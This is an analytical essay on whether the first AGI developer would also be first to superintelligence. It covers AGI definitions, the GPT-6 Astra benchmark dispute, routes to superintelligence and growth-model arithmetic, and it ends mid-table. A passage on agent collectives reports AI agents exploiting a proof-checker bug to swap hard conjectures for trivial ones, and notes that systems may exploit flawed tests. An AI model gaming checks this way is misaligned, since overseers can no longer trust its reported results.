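# Would the First Organisation to Build AGI Also Be the First to Build Superintelligence?

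## AGI, superintelligence and what it means to be first

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system about as capable as a typical person on most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is a general AI system that far exceeds people in virtually all domains; stricter definitions also require it to exceed large organisations of experts. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind technical report on what might come after AGI, notes that many of the largest AI organisations now treat AGI as a target for the next decade.

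Which organisation will build AGI first and which will build superintelligence first are separate questions, but people often conflate them. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) begin with the belief that the country with the first AGI could dominate the world. A few pages later, they report the same claim about whoever reaches superintelligence first. They also note that in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to the US Congress, recommended a state programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. Conflating the two milestones does no harm if the first AGI developer also builds the first superintelligence, but that assumption needs an argument.

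Suppose developer A builds AGI in January and developer B builds it in July. A's lead, meaning how much earlier it reaches a given capability than the next developer, is six months. Whether A also builds superintelligence first depends on each developer's transition time, which is how long it takes to get from AGI to superintelligence. If A needs three months, it has superintelligence in April, before B has AGI. If A needs three years, B will get there first if it needs less than two and a half. So a forecaster could be certain that A will build the first AGI and still have little idea who will build the first superintelligence.

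### Where people set the two bars

Writers described superintelligence long before "AGI" was a common term. In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Good reasoned that such a machine could design better machines, since designing machines is one of those activities, and he called the result an intelligence explosion. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word for any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Neither writer quantified "far" or "greatly".

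In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) defines AGI as general intelligence at human level "or beyond", and super-intelligence as intelligence above the human level. Read literally, these definitions leave almost no transition between the two, since a system slightly more intelligent than people is already a super-intelligence. Hutter also distinguishes a speed explosion, in which computing resources grow rapidly, from an intelligence explosion, in which intelligence itself rises rapidly to far beyond the human level. A developer's computing resources could therefore grow rapidly without much increase in the intelligence of its systems.

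Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the single threshold for AGI with a scale, the *Levels of AGI*. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) lists the levels. An "Emerging" system is about equal to an unskilled person. A "Competent" system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Each level has a narrow and a general version, so AlphaGo is a narrow Virtuoso because it plays only the board game Go. Morris and colleagues call a general Superhuman system artificial superintelligence, according to the version of their table in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024).

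Genewein and colleagues set AGI at the "Competent" level, which they describe as median human performance on most cognitive tasks. This is slightly looser than the 50th percentile of *skilled* adults. They set superintelligence well above the highest level, because they compare it with organisations instead of individuals. On virtually any task, it must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, roughly a whole research field or a large corporation, who work on that single problem for ten years. It must also finish in a tenth of the time or less. The experts have only the technology of 2010. Otherwise the definition would be self-defeating, since the group could use modern AI to build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem.

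They also considered a harder test, under which a system counts as superintelligent only if adding a large group of humans to it makes virtually no difference to its performance. They set this test aside, partly because people working with strong AI might keep contributing far into the superhuman range. Both tests rest on a continuous scale, the Legg–Hutter score, which is an agent's average performance over all computable tasks, with more weight on simpler ones. Nobody can compute the score for a real system, but AGI and superintelligence can be understood as two regions of this scale, whose exact boundaries are a matter of choice.

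### How the bar changes the transition

If the definition of superintelligence is fixed, a more demanding definition of AGI shortens the transition between them. Rendall and colleagues count a system as AGI when it does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Genewein and colleagues consider a system at expert level across the board to be already past AGI and partway to superintelligence. A forecaster who uses the first definition of AGI and the "Superhuman" level for superintelligence might therefore expect the transition to take months. Another who starts at the median person and ends at the tens of thousands of experts might expect it to take a decade, even if the two agree about every event in between.

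The definition of AGI can also change which developer counts as first, because AI systems are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. One developer might have a broad system that outperforms the median person at every task, while a competitor has one that matches the best scientists and programmers but fails at some ordinary task. The first developer wins if the definition requires beating the median person across the board, but the competitor wins if it gives heavy weight to expert research.

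Jaggedness also means that the first AGI will differ from a typical person. Current models already exceed people in many respects but lack generality, so Genewein and colleagues conclude that the first AGI will be superhuman on many tasks from the start. AGI arrives only when the weakest important ability is good enough, and by then the stronger ones will have had years to improve further. They also point to the advantages of software over brains: faster input and output, faster thinking, larger working memory, freedom to move between computers, perfect copying, and direct sharing of what each copy has learned. All of these grow with computing power, so a developer with one AGI and a large data centre has a much larger workforce on the first day than a developer with the same AGI and a small data centre.

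Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do part or all of the work of building better AI systems, can begin before AGI. If AI systems become highly skilled at programming, running experiments and preparing training data before they master the last everyday ability that AGI requires, a developer could use them to speed up its own progress before it has AGI. Mild forms of self-improvement probably exist already. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that models are producing better training data for their successors. The developer whose system is most useful for AI research might therefore reach superintelligence first, even if another developer's system, with fewer gaps in its abilities, was the first AGI.

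### Three ambiguities in "first"

The most natural reading of "first developer" is the organisation that first has a working system, even if it hasn't announced or released it. Outsiders mostly see releases, which can lag behind development. Axios (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra to add safety testing after finding that the model's hacking abilities could reach the "critical" threshold of its safety rules. OpenAI then abandoned the planned rollout of the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, as Live Science reports in *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Both cases show that the order of release is an unreliable guide to the order of building, though neither shows a hidden AGI. The problem is likely to be worse for superintelligence, because a developer that keeps its AGI in-house for research could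 be well on the way to superintelligence before anyone else knows the transition has started.

Organisations also have a stake in whether they declare AGI. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft once made AGI a contractual trigger. When a journalist asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, its president, Greg Brockman, replied that the term no longer had that role and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (*The New Stack*, quoted in Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026). Siegler thinks AGI has become a marketing term. A declaration that has no contractual consequences and helps sales is weak evidence of when AGI was achieved.

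A second ambiguity is whether AGI has a definite arrival date. A definition based on percentile levels across "most tasks" doesn't give an exact date when a system qualifies, and two competent judges can choose dates a year or more apart. If the developers are only months apart, the judges may therefore disagree about which one was first.

The organisation itself may also change between the two milestones. One developer could buy another, two could merge, or a government could take over a company and pool it with its rivals, which is roughly what a Manhattan Project for AGI might involve. Forecasters therefore need to decide beforehand what counts as the same organisation. One workable convention is to go by who controls the model and the computers that run it, so that a nationalised laboratory counts as a new developer even if it keeps the same researchers, though other conventions are defensible.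 The answer also depends on whether the question is about companies or countries. If one American company overtakes another between the milestones, the United States is still first to both. A claim that the United States would be first to both is therefore easier to defend than the same claim about any single American firm.

### GPT-6 Astra and the blurred threshold

The launch of Astra on 3 September 2026 made the second ambiguity a public dispute. Axios reported that Brockman told reporters he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials. Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. Brockman reshared the claim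 and wrote that the AGI era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one", as quoted in Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. So even Brockman, who thinks AGI has arrived or nearly arrived, leaves open which of three successive models marks its arrival.

Much of the argument depended on one benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation. It puts an AI system into unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, and the system has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. Humans can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two headline scores, 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that connects the model to the game. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and it let Astra carry forward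 only the notes it chose to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also kept Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long histories. At the lowest reasoning setting the gap was wider, 35.2% against 96.7%.

OpenAI reported 99.9% in its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, and added in a footnote that the changed settings better match real-world use and do not specifically target the benchmark. In July it had already argued, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did far better with the same two features switched on. The point about real-world use is fair, since a person playing the games remembers earlier moves, but a comparison between developers needs equal conditions. Many readers saw Astra's 99.9% next to Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like figures, 62.7%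 and 7.8%, still show an enormous jump. TNW gives them in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, after making the faulty comparison itself.

Even if everyone accepted the 99.9% score, it would not settle whether Astra is AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra did very well on efficiency, using fewer moves than the median successful human player on 96% of levels with the Provider Adapter, but ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. It expects a future AGI to solve the games under the Standard harness too, and it points out that the games, unlike the real world, are deterministic and closed-ended.

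Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI companies' claims, accepted that Astra was a real advance. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he objected that success on ARC-AGI does not prove AGI, despite the benchmark's name, and that nobody outside the company knows how robust the new ability is. He expected plenty of failures on open-ended tasks. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus had already argued in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that AGI originally meant flexible competence under novelty, and that people who announce it based on benchmarks have quietly redefined the term. Marcus also replied to Huang, the head of Nvidia, whose chips were used to train Astra. He said Huang had offered neither evidence nor a definition, and asked whether Huang didn't have a financial incentive to declare AGI (Fortune, 2026). Marcus said Astra meets one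 or two of the ten points in his own definition.

In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the consultancy Forrester accuses Marcus of redefining AGI himself, arguing that several of his ten requirements describe something closer to superintelligence. Whether or not its headline is right, Forrester has a point that the definition matters. If the bar is low, OpenAI may be the first AGI developer, and the transition to superintelligence may already have begun. Under Marcus's requirements, nobody has built AGI yet, and the first developer to do so will be much closer to superintelligence.

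Other measures of AGI do not give a single date for its arrival either. OpenAI's founding charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and Business Standard contrasts this definition with Astra's scores of 59.3% on a benchmark of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on one of multi-step workflows. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and his co-authors proposed an AGI score over ten cognitive domains in 2025, and GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, scored 57%, according to an earlier article in Fortune (2026). Google DeepMind researchers attribute the disagreement to a lack of empirical grounding, and in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) they propose a taxonomy of the human abilities that a proper test would have to cover.

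Even with an agreed definition of AGI, it might be unclear who built it first. In OpenAI's own launch table, Claude Fable 5.1, from its competitor Anthropic, scores higher than Astra on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (65.7 against 61.2) and on the exam-style benchmark Humanity's Last Exam (65.0% against 57.2%), but lower on computer hacking and advanced mathematics. If Astra passes the median person on most cognitive tasks, Fable 5.1 or an older model may have done so before it. The published scores are not enough to tell, because they cover games, mathematics, code and office software, while the definition covers most of what people do with their minds.

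### From the first question to the second

For all this blur, the logic that connects the two questions is simple once someone has fixed the bars. A developer X can be first to superintelligence in two ways: it builds the first AGI and stays ahead, or another developer builds the first AGI and X overtakes it. Adding the two gives

P(X first to ASI) = P(X first to AGI) × P(X stays ahead, given that it was first to AGI) + the sum, over every other developer Y, of P(Y first to AGI) × P(X overtakes, given that Y was first to AGI).

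"Stays ahead" here means only that X reaches superintelligence before anyone else; X may fall behind for a while and recover. If there is some chance that nobody ever builds superintelligence, the developers' probabilities of building it first add up to less than one.

Suppose three developers have chances of 50%, 30% and 20% of building the first AGI. Suppose also that the first to build AGI has the same chance of building the first superintelligence whichever developer it is, and that the other two split the remaining chance equally.

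| Chance that the first AGI developer stays ahead | A first to ASI | B first to ASI | C first to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 49% | 30% | 21% |
| 70% | 42.5% | 31.5% | 26% |
| One in three | 33% | 33% | 33% |

In the top row, a forecast of who will build AGI first can be used almost unchanged to forecast who will build superintelligence first, but in the bottom row it has no predictive value. If the chance of staying ahead were even lower, for example because governments restricted whoever built AGI first, A would go from being the favourite to build superintelligence first to being an outsider.

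The chance of keeping the lead would differ between developers. A developer that reached AGI first through computing power may well keep its advantage, while one that got there through a clever idea may lose it as soon as others learn the idea. The chance of reaching superintelligence first without having reached AGI first matters most for actors that hardly appear in AGI forecasts. For example, a government programme that starts only after the first AGI exists can still be first to superintelligence.

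Suppose organisation A builds AGI first and organisation B builds it later. A will also reach superintelligence first unless B's transition from AGI to superintelligence is shorter than A's by at least the length of A's lead. With a six-month lead, A stays ahead if its transition takes five months longer than B's, but not if it takes seven months longer. If A's whole transition is shorter than its lead, B cannot win however fast its own transition is. If the transitions take many years, they could easily differ by more than six months.

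A lead in time is different from a capability gap, which is the difference in capability between two developers at one moment. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, grows about tenfold a year. They multiply yearly gains of 1.5 times in hardware, 2.5 times in spending and 3 times in algorithms, then round down. If two developers follow that trend six months apart, the leader has about 3.2 times the follower's effective compute at any moment. If recursive self-improvement raised the growth to a thousandfold a year for both, the lead would still be six months, but the leader would have about 32 times as much effective compute as the follower. The capability gap would widen even though the follower still reached each point six months after the leader.

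## Four routes from AGI to superintelligence and the developers each would favour

A developer with a six-month lead keeps it if its rival follows the same trend, but the two may follow different trends once AGI exists, depending on how AGI leads to superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes: scaling up the methods that produced AGI, replacing those methods with a new paradigm, organising many AGIs into a collective, and recursive improvement. A developer can pursue several routes at once, and progress on one can speed up another.

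Genewein and colleagues write about the technology and don't ask which developer would reach superintelligence first. The claims below about who would benefit are inferences from how each route works, and someone could accept the whole technical account and still dispute those inferences.

### Scaling up AGI

Scaling means building larger models with more training data and more computing power, the approach that drove the past decade of progress. Developers now use some of that computing power to let models reason for longer before they answer, rather than only to train them. Scaling is the only route with a track record that forecasters can extrapolate.

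The tenfold yearly growth in effective compute is the rounded product of trends in hardware, spending and algorithms. Each year, chips provide 1.5 times as much computing power per dollar and spending on chips grows to 2.5 times its previous level, which together multiply computing power by 3.75. Better algorithms also cut the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance to about a third each year, which multiplies effective compute by a further 3, for a total of 11.25. Ten years of tenfold growth would multiply effective compute by ten billion.

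The figure for algorithms is very uncertain. Genewein and colleagues also cite an estimate of 6 times a year. An essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives a best guess of 10 times, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. That guess counts better training data as well as better algorithms, and its author calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". The choice of figure changes how much a six-month lead is worth:

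| Assumption | Yearly growth in effective compute | Leader's advantage with a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms 3 times, investment flat | 4.5 times | 2.1 times |
| Algorithms 2 times | 7.5 times | 2.7 times |
| Algorithms 3 times | 11.25 times | 3.4 times |
| Algorithms 6 times | 22.5 times | 4.7 times |
| Algorithms 10 times | 37.5 times | 6.1 times |
| Algorithms 50 times | 187.5 times | 13.7 times |

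The last column is also roughly the factor a follower would have to make up by buying more chips. A rich company or a government might manage a factor of two or three, but probably not fourteen.

A follower can also catch up gradually. Suppose the leader has three times the follower's effective compute when it reaches AGI, and increases it tenfold a year. If the follower invests more aggressively and increases its own fifteenfold a year, it catches up after about 2.7 years. The follower would then be first to superintelligence if scaling takes four years to reach it, but not if it takes two. So scaling favours whoever can use the most computing power over the whole transition, which may or may not be the first AGI developer.

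A developer that owes its AGI to a clever algorithm is especially vulnerable if the algorithm leaks, because some algorithms bring larger gains to developers with more computing power. Epoch AI's essay describes an experiment comparing the transformer, the neural network design behind today's leading models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a training run of 10^15 calculations, but 26 times as efficient in one of 3 × 10^16. If the next important algorithm behaves the same way, the developer with the most computing power will gain most from it, whoever invented it. However, these training runs were tiny by current standards, and the pattern may not hold in the largest ones.

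Genewein and colleagues conclude that an individual system will probably need new ideas as well as scale to reach superintelligence. They accept that, in theory, more computing power means more intelligence, because intelligence is largely search: learning is a search through hypotheses, and planning is a search through possible futures. In practice, brute-force search fails even in chess, and strong programs depend on built-in or learned assumptions about where to look. Those assumptions save an enormous amount of computing power, but they also limit what a system can eventually do, and more computing power can't remove that limit. Letting today's models reason for longer also stops helping fairly soon.

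Scaling may also run out of inputs. High-quality human text could be exhausted later this decade, and models can degrade when developers naively train them on the output of earlier models. Simulations, trial and error, and carefully selected AI output may supply the missing data. Shortages of money, chips and energy are harder to overcome, and large clusters spend time moving data between chips, which reduces the return on each additional chip. If money is the main constraint, a developer that sells its AGI widely can pay for the next round of scaling, while one that keeps its AGI in-house needs a backer to fund it.

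### A change of paradigm

Developers currently train a large transformer to predict human-generated data, tune it in several further stages, and then freeze it, so it stops learning once in use. Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that this isn't enough even for AGI. Researchers are working on the missing pieces, such as continual learning and much longer memory. Genewein and colleagues regard these as evolutions of the present paradigm. A paradigm shift would be a sharper break, such as a completely new architecture or training procedure. They think such shifts are almost impossible to predict, and likely to come only when the old methods can't be improved much further.

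Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, believes a break from large language models (LLMs) is unavoidable. He told the Financial Times that LLMs are a dead end for superintelligence because they do not understand the physical world, according to Storyboard18's *Godfather of AI Yann LeCun tells tech industry everything it knows about AI is wrong* (2026). Brown University (2026) quotes him as calling the industry's bet that LLMs will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". His alternative is a world model, which predicts the state of the world after an action so that a machine can plan. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) reports that he points to the absence of domestic robots, and of cars that drive themselves everywhere, as evidence of what LLMs lack.

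Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, takes a milder position. He told Dwarkesh Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), that a hundred times more scale would make a difference but wouldn't transform everything, and that the field was returning to an "age of research". His main reason is that models generalise far worse than people. He compares today's models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, and says a student who does very well after 100 hours will probably have the better career. He also suspects that developers choose training tasks with benchmarks in mind, which would help explain why models look better in tests than at work.

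Both men made these claims before GPT-6 Astra came out. Its leap over its predecessor on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 is some evidence against Sutskever's complaint about generalisation. It is weaker evidence against LeCun, since turn-based games are very different from the physical world. LeCun's disagreement with the rest of the field may be narrower than it sounds. In an interview that Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes, he says that human-level AI won't come from "just scaling up LLMs". Genewein and colleagues agree that pure scaling won't suffice but, unlike LeCun, leave open the possibility that additions to present systems might.

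The order of developers depends on where present methods reach their limit. If they fall short of AGI, as LeCun expects, the first AGI will already use the new paradigm, and its developer will have the right technology for the next step. A newcomer may well overtake today's leaders in that case, but it would do so before AGI and could then be first to both milestones. A paradigm change comes between the milestones only if present methods are good enough for AGI but not for superintelligence. The first AGI developer would then have the wrong technology, along with data centres, software and staff suited to it.

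The best argument for this middle case is the "abstraction barrier", a hypothesis that Genewein and colleagues credit to their co-author Alexander Lerchner. Today's models learn from concepts that people have already formed, and they may be unable to form fundamentally new ones from raw data. Genewein and colleagues think it highly improbable that a modern model trained on just as much text, but with only the scientific knowledge from before Newton, could reason its way to general relativity without the concepts of calculus or universal gravitation. A system with this limitation could match people in every area, and even outwork them, without going far beyond the ideas they gave it.

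Even so, they find it implausible that progress would stall exactly at human level, since several frictions would have to be hard barriers at once. They think, with low confidence, that AI is more likely either to level off before AGI or to pass fairly smoothly into weak superintelligence. If they are right, the first AGI developer will probably not be stuck with the wrong technology, though the possibility is too serious to ignore.

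If it does happen, a newcomer has no old business to protect and may have spent years on an approach that the incumbents dismissed. But it also has to prove that the approach works. Genewein and colleagues warn that a new paradigm may show its worth only at large scale, which takes heavy investment and may require different hardware and software. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion, according to Brown University. Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). Those sums pay for a lot of research, but it's unclear whether they would pay for a decisive demonstration. If the demonstration is public, the incumbents can copy the idea and run it on far more chips. To reach superintelligence first, the newcomer therefore has to make the discovery early and keep others from using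 it for long enough.

A change of paradigm could also move the lead to another country. SBS's *Yann LeCun Launches AMI to Challenge the LLM Paradigm with World Models* (2026) reports that AMI is based in Paris. If AMI succeeded after AGI was built but before superintelligence was, even the relatively safe prediction that the United States would be first to both could fail.

### Could AGI find the new paradigm itself?

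However, the first AGI developer could set its AGIs to work on the search. Genewein and colleagues note that even systems short of AGI may speed up this research. They compare it with Moore's law, the exponential improvement in computer chips, which now takes about 18 times as many researchers to sustain as it did in the 1970s. Training that many more people takes years. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, a developer could run 18 times as many artificial researchers for the same cost after little more than a year. It could do so within hours by diverting computing power from other work. A newcomer with a few hundred human scientists would be heavily outnumbered.

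How much this helps depends on why the old paradigm failed. If the missing piece is something like continual learning, where people already have plausible ideas and need to try many variants, a huge artificial workforce should find it quickly, and the incumbent would be the favourite despite starting with the wrong technology. But if the obstacle is the abstraction barrier, the AGIs lack the ability the search requires, and running a million copies would not supply it. They could still run experiments and check their human colleagues' ideas, which might help a great deal, but the crucial idea could come from anywhere.

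The newcomer may also have access to AGI. If the first developer sells its system to the public, a small laboratory can rent thousands of artificial researchers and have them pursue its own approach. A developer that worries about newcomers therefore has a reason to keep its AGI to itself, although it would lose revenue it might need for scaling.

### Collectives of AGI agents

On the third route, superintelligence would come from a large organisation of AGIs, none of which has to be much more intelligent than a person. A research institute can solve problems that none of its members could solve alone, and a large enough organisation of AGIs might do the same at a superhuman level. Under Genewein and colleagues' definition, one superintelligence may consist of millions of instances. AGIs could be copied easily and communicate quickly, which would help such an organisation grow and coordinate.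 An AGI chief executive could more or less literally talk to every employee, so the organisation would need fewer layers of management.

Running all these copies takes chips and energy, and nobody knows how much intelligence adding more would produce. Some tasks divide easily into parts, but others have steps that must be done in order. Human groups benefit from members with different skills, and copies of one model might not provide the same benefit even with different instructions. Coordination also becomes harder as the group grows. Genewein and colleagues call for "multi-agent scaling laws" to quantify these effects, but researchers have only begun to look for such laws.

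Large groups can also fail in ways that individual systems don't. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 case study by Paglieri and co-authors, in which AI agents at a simulated conference had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a conjecture with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly. Other agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they could not punish the cheats. A developer with the largest collective could therefore have much less useful capability than expected from its number of agents.

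If one developer owns and directs the whole collective, this route resembles scaling. The first AGI developer has no rival until another developer has an AGI of similar quality, after which the advantage passes to whoever can run more copies. But Genewein and colleagues also consider a market in which agents trade services and coordinate through prices and auctions. The agents might come from several developers and work for hundreds of different firms. Such a market could meet the test for superintelligence even if no participant did. Under the convention that the first developer is whoever controls the model and the computers, no organisation would be first to superintelligence in that case, even if everyone agreed on who was first to AGI.

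An intermediate case is a company that owns no leading model but rents AGIs from several suppliers and organises them better than anyone else. It could in principle build the first superintelligent organisation, but its position would be precarious because its suppliers could raise prices, withdraw access or copy how it organises its agents.

### Recursive improvement

Genewein and colleagues divide recursive improvement into three mechanisms, which they compare with human evolution. In the "genetic" mechanism, AI systems improve the code and hardware designs of their successors. In the "memetic" one, they produce data, such as proofs, software tools and good answers, that later systems can use or learn from. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, became superhuman this way without any change to its design. It used search to find better moves than its neural network would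 have chosen alone, then trained the network on them, which made the next search more effective. In the "cooperative" mechanism, specialised agents do the same work with fewer resources, and the group uses the savings to grow and specialise further. These gains compound, unlike those from simply running a larger collective.

All else being equal, recursive improvement favours the developer that starts first, because each improvement helps to produce the next. The size of the advantage depends on the growth equations. The first developer to start may not be the first to build AGI, since recursive improvement can begin before AGI.

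The mechanisms may also favour different developers. Improvements in code favour the developer with the best artificial researchers and the most computing power for experiments, and that developer can keep the results secret. Improvements through data may favour the developer with the most users. Genewein and colleagues suggest that a model serving millions or billions of people could generate large amounts of training data just beyond its current ability. A developer that hides its AGI in-house protects its improvements in code but gives up much of the improvement it could get from users' data.

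The process could also stall. Artificial researchers still have to wait for experiments, which tend to become larger as research advances, and nobody can speed up the manufacture of better chips at will. Repeated training on a system's own output often reaches a plateau or makes the system worse. Genewein and colleagues give particular weight to what they call the evaluation problem. AlphaZero had a perfect test of progress, because every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, but no comparable test exists for general intelligence above the human level. A system under strong pressure to score well on an imperfect test may exploit the test's flaws instead of becoming more capable. A developer with better tests could therefore overtake one that started earlier. Late starters also have time to catch up if everyone stalls at about the same level.

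Governments or the public could slow any of these routes. Genewein and colleagues mention accidents, misuse and social backlash as possible causes, while economic and military competition makes a slowdown less likely. A slowdown everywhere might leave the order of developers unchanged, but a rule that binds only the leader's country would give developers elsewhere time to overtake. Genewein and colleagues also list a licence requirement above a certain amount of computing power as one possible instrument. This would apply to the developer that is scaling up its AGI, but might not apply to a newcomer whose paradigm needs far less computing power.

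## Growth models of the transition and what they do to a lead

Recursive improvement speeds up research, but research also gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. Growth models use equations to describe how the balance between these two effects determines the speed of the transition. Most of them cover a single developer, so the two-developer comparisons below are simple arithmetic based on the equations, not results from the papers.

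### The growth equation

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from an equation that many recent models share:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A measures an AI system's ability, dA/dt is the rate at which A rises, and k sets the overall pace. The exponent r determines how ability feeds back into progress. If r = 1, twice the ability brings twice the gain, so A grows by the same percentage every month, which is ordinary exponential growth. If r is below 1, the percentage falls as A rises. With r = 0.5, A grows only with the square of time. If r is above 1, the percentage keeps rising and A reaches infinity in a finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity.

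Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects real AI systems to become infinitely capable. Something would interrupt the process first, but the equation could still fit an important part of the path.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate the difference with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. Its hardware is fixed, but enough papers double its efficiency, so the same chips can run two copies, then four. Suppose the first doubling takes 2 papers, the next 6 and the next 18. The doublings then take 2 months, 3 months and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each doubling instead needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, they take 2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months, and infinitely many of them fit into eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but because the workforce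 doubles each time, progress speeds up if the work needed for a doubling grows by less than a factor of two.

### Where the exponent comes from

Ord derives r from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technological progress in general:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated effort. If λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The positive number β represents ideas getting harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, percentage growth in A slows because better technology doesn't add researchers.

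When AI does the research, better technology does bring extra labour. If A measures how efficiently AI uses computing power, and C is the amount of computing power, then the AI workforce is L = CA. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

So r = 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, meaning the extra workers more than make up for the harder problems.

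Eth and Davidson also use the letter r, but for the number of times software doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. This number, called "returns to research" here, is λ/β in Ord's notation. It exceeds 1 exactly when Ord's exponent does, but the two values can be far apart. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, has a median of 1.2 for returns to research, but its median assumptions correspond to an exponent of only 1.05 in Ord's equation. Anyone who put 1.2 into that equation would therefore get a much faster explosion than Davidson and Houlden predict.

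Ord also points out that A in this derivation measures efficiency, so the explosion is in the amount of AI labour and could happen without any single system becoming more intelligent. He regards this result as something of a lower bound, since the AI workforce could also work on making its successors more intelligent.

### Two developers on the same curve

Suppose two developers follow the same curve three months apart. If r = 1, the ratio between their abilities never changes. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the leader always has about 1.8 times as much as the follower.

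With r = 2, the ratio grows. In the following example, the leader starts with an ability of 1 and would reach the asymptote at month 12, while the follower would reach it at month 15.

| Month | Leader's ability | Follower's ability | Ratio | Months left for leader | Months left for follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 12 | 15 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 | 9 | 12 |
| 9 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
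| 11 | 12 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The follower is three months behind in every row, but by month 11 it has only a quarter of the leader's ability. If r is below 1, the ratio of the leader's ability to the follower's shrinks over time instead. With r = 0.5, a leader that has been on the curve for 12 months is 1.8 times as capable as a follower that has been on it for 9. After 60 months, with the same three-month lead, it is only 1.1 times as capable.

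So if two developers follow the same curve, the first to AGI is also the first to superintelligence, whatever the value of r. Without an intelligence explosion the transition would be slower, but that alone wouldn't let the follower catch up.

A wider capability gap can still matter. Ord warns that recursive self-improvement would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, making it more likely that the winner takes all. The gap also measures how hard the leader has become to overtake. With r = 2, the time left is inversely proportional to ability, so the ratio in the table is also how many times faster the follower would have to move from that month on to catch up. At month 0 the follower needs to be 25% faster, but at month 11 it needs to be four times as fast. However, an exponent of 2 is far above Forethought's median. With an exponent of 1.05, each doubling of software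 speeds up progress by only about 3.5%.

### When a follower overtakes

The follower can win only by going through the transition faster than the leader. Suppose the leader reaches AGI at month 0 and superintelligence at month T. The follower reaches AGI at month L and then moves m times as fast as the leader did at the same level of ability, so its own transition takes T/m months. It reaches superintelligence at month L + T/m, and is first if

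L < T(1 − 1/m)

With m = 1.5, the follower can be almost 8 months late if the leader's transition takes 24 months, but only 2 months late if it takes 6.

Computing power is the most obvious source of extra speed. In Ord's version of the equation, speed is proportional to computing power, C, raised to the power λ. With Forethought's value of λ = 0.6, a follower needs about twice the leader's computing power to move 1.5 times as fast.

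| Follower's speed relative to leader's | Computing power needed | Tolerable lag if T = 6 months | If T = 24 months | If T = 60 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 0.5 months | 2.2 months | 5.5 months |
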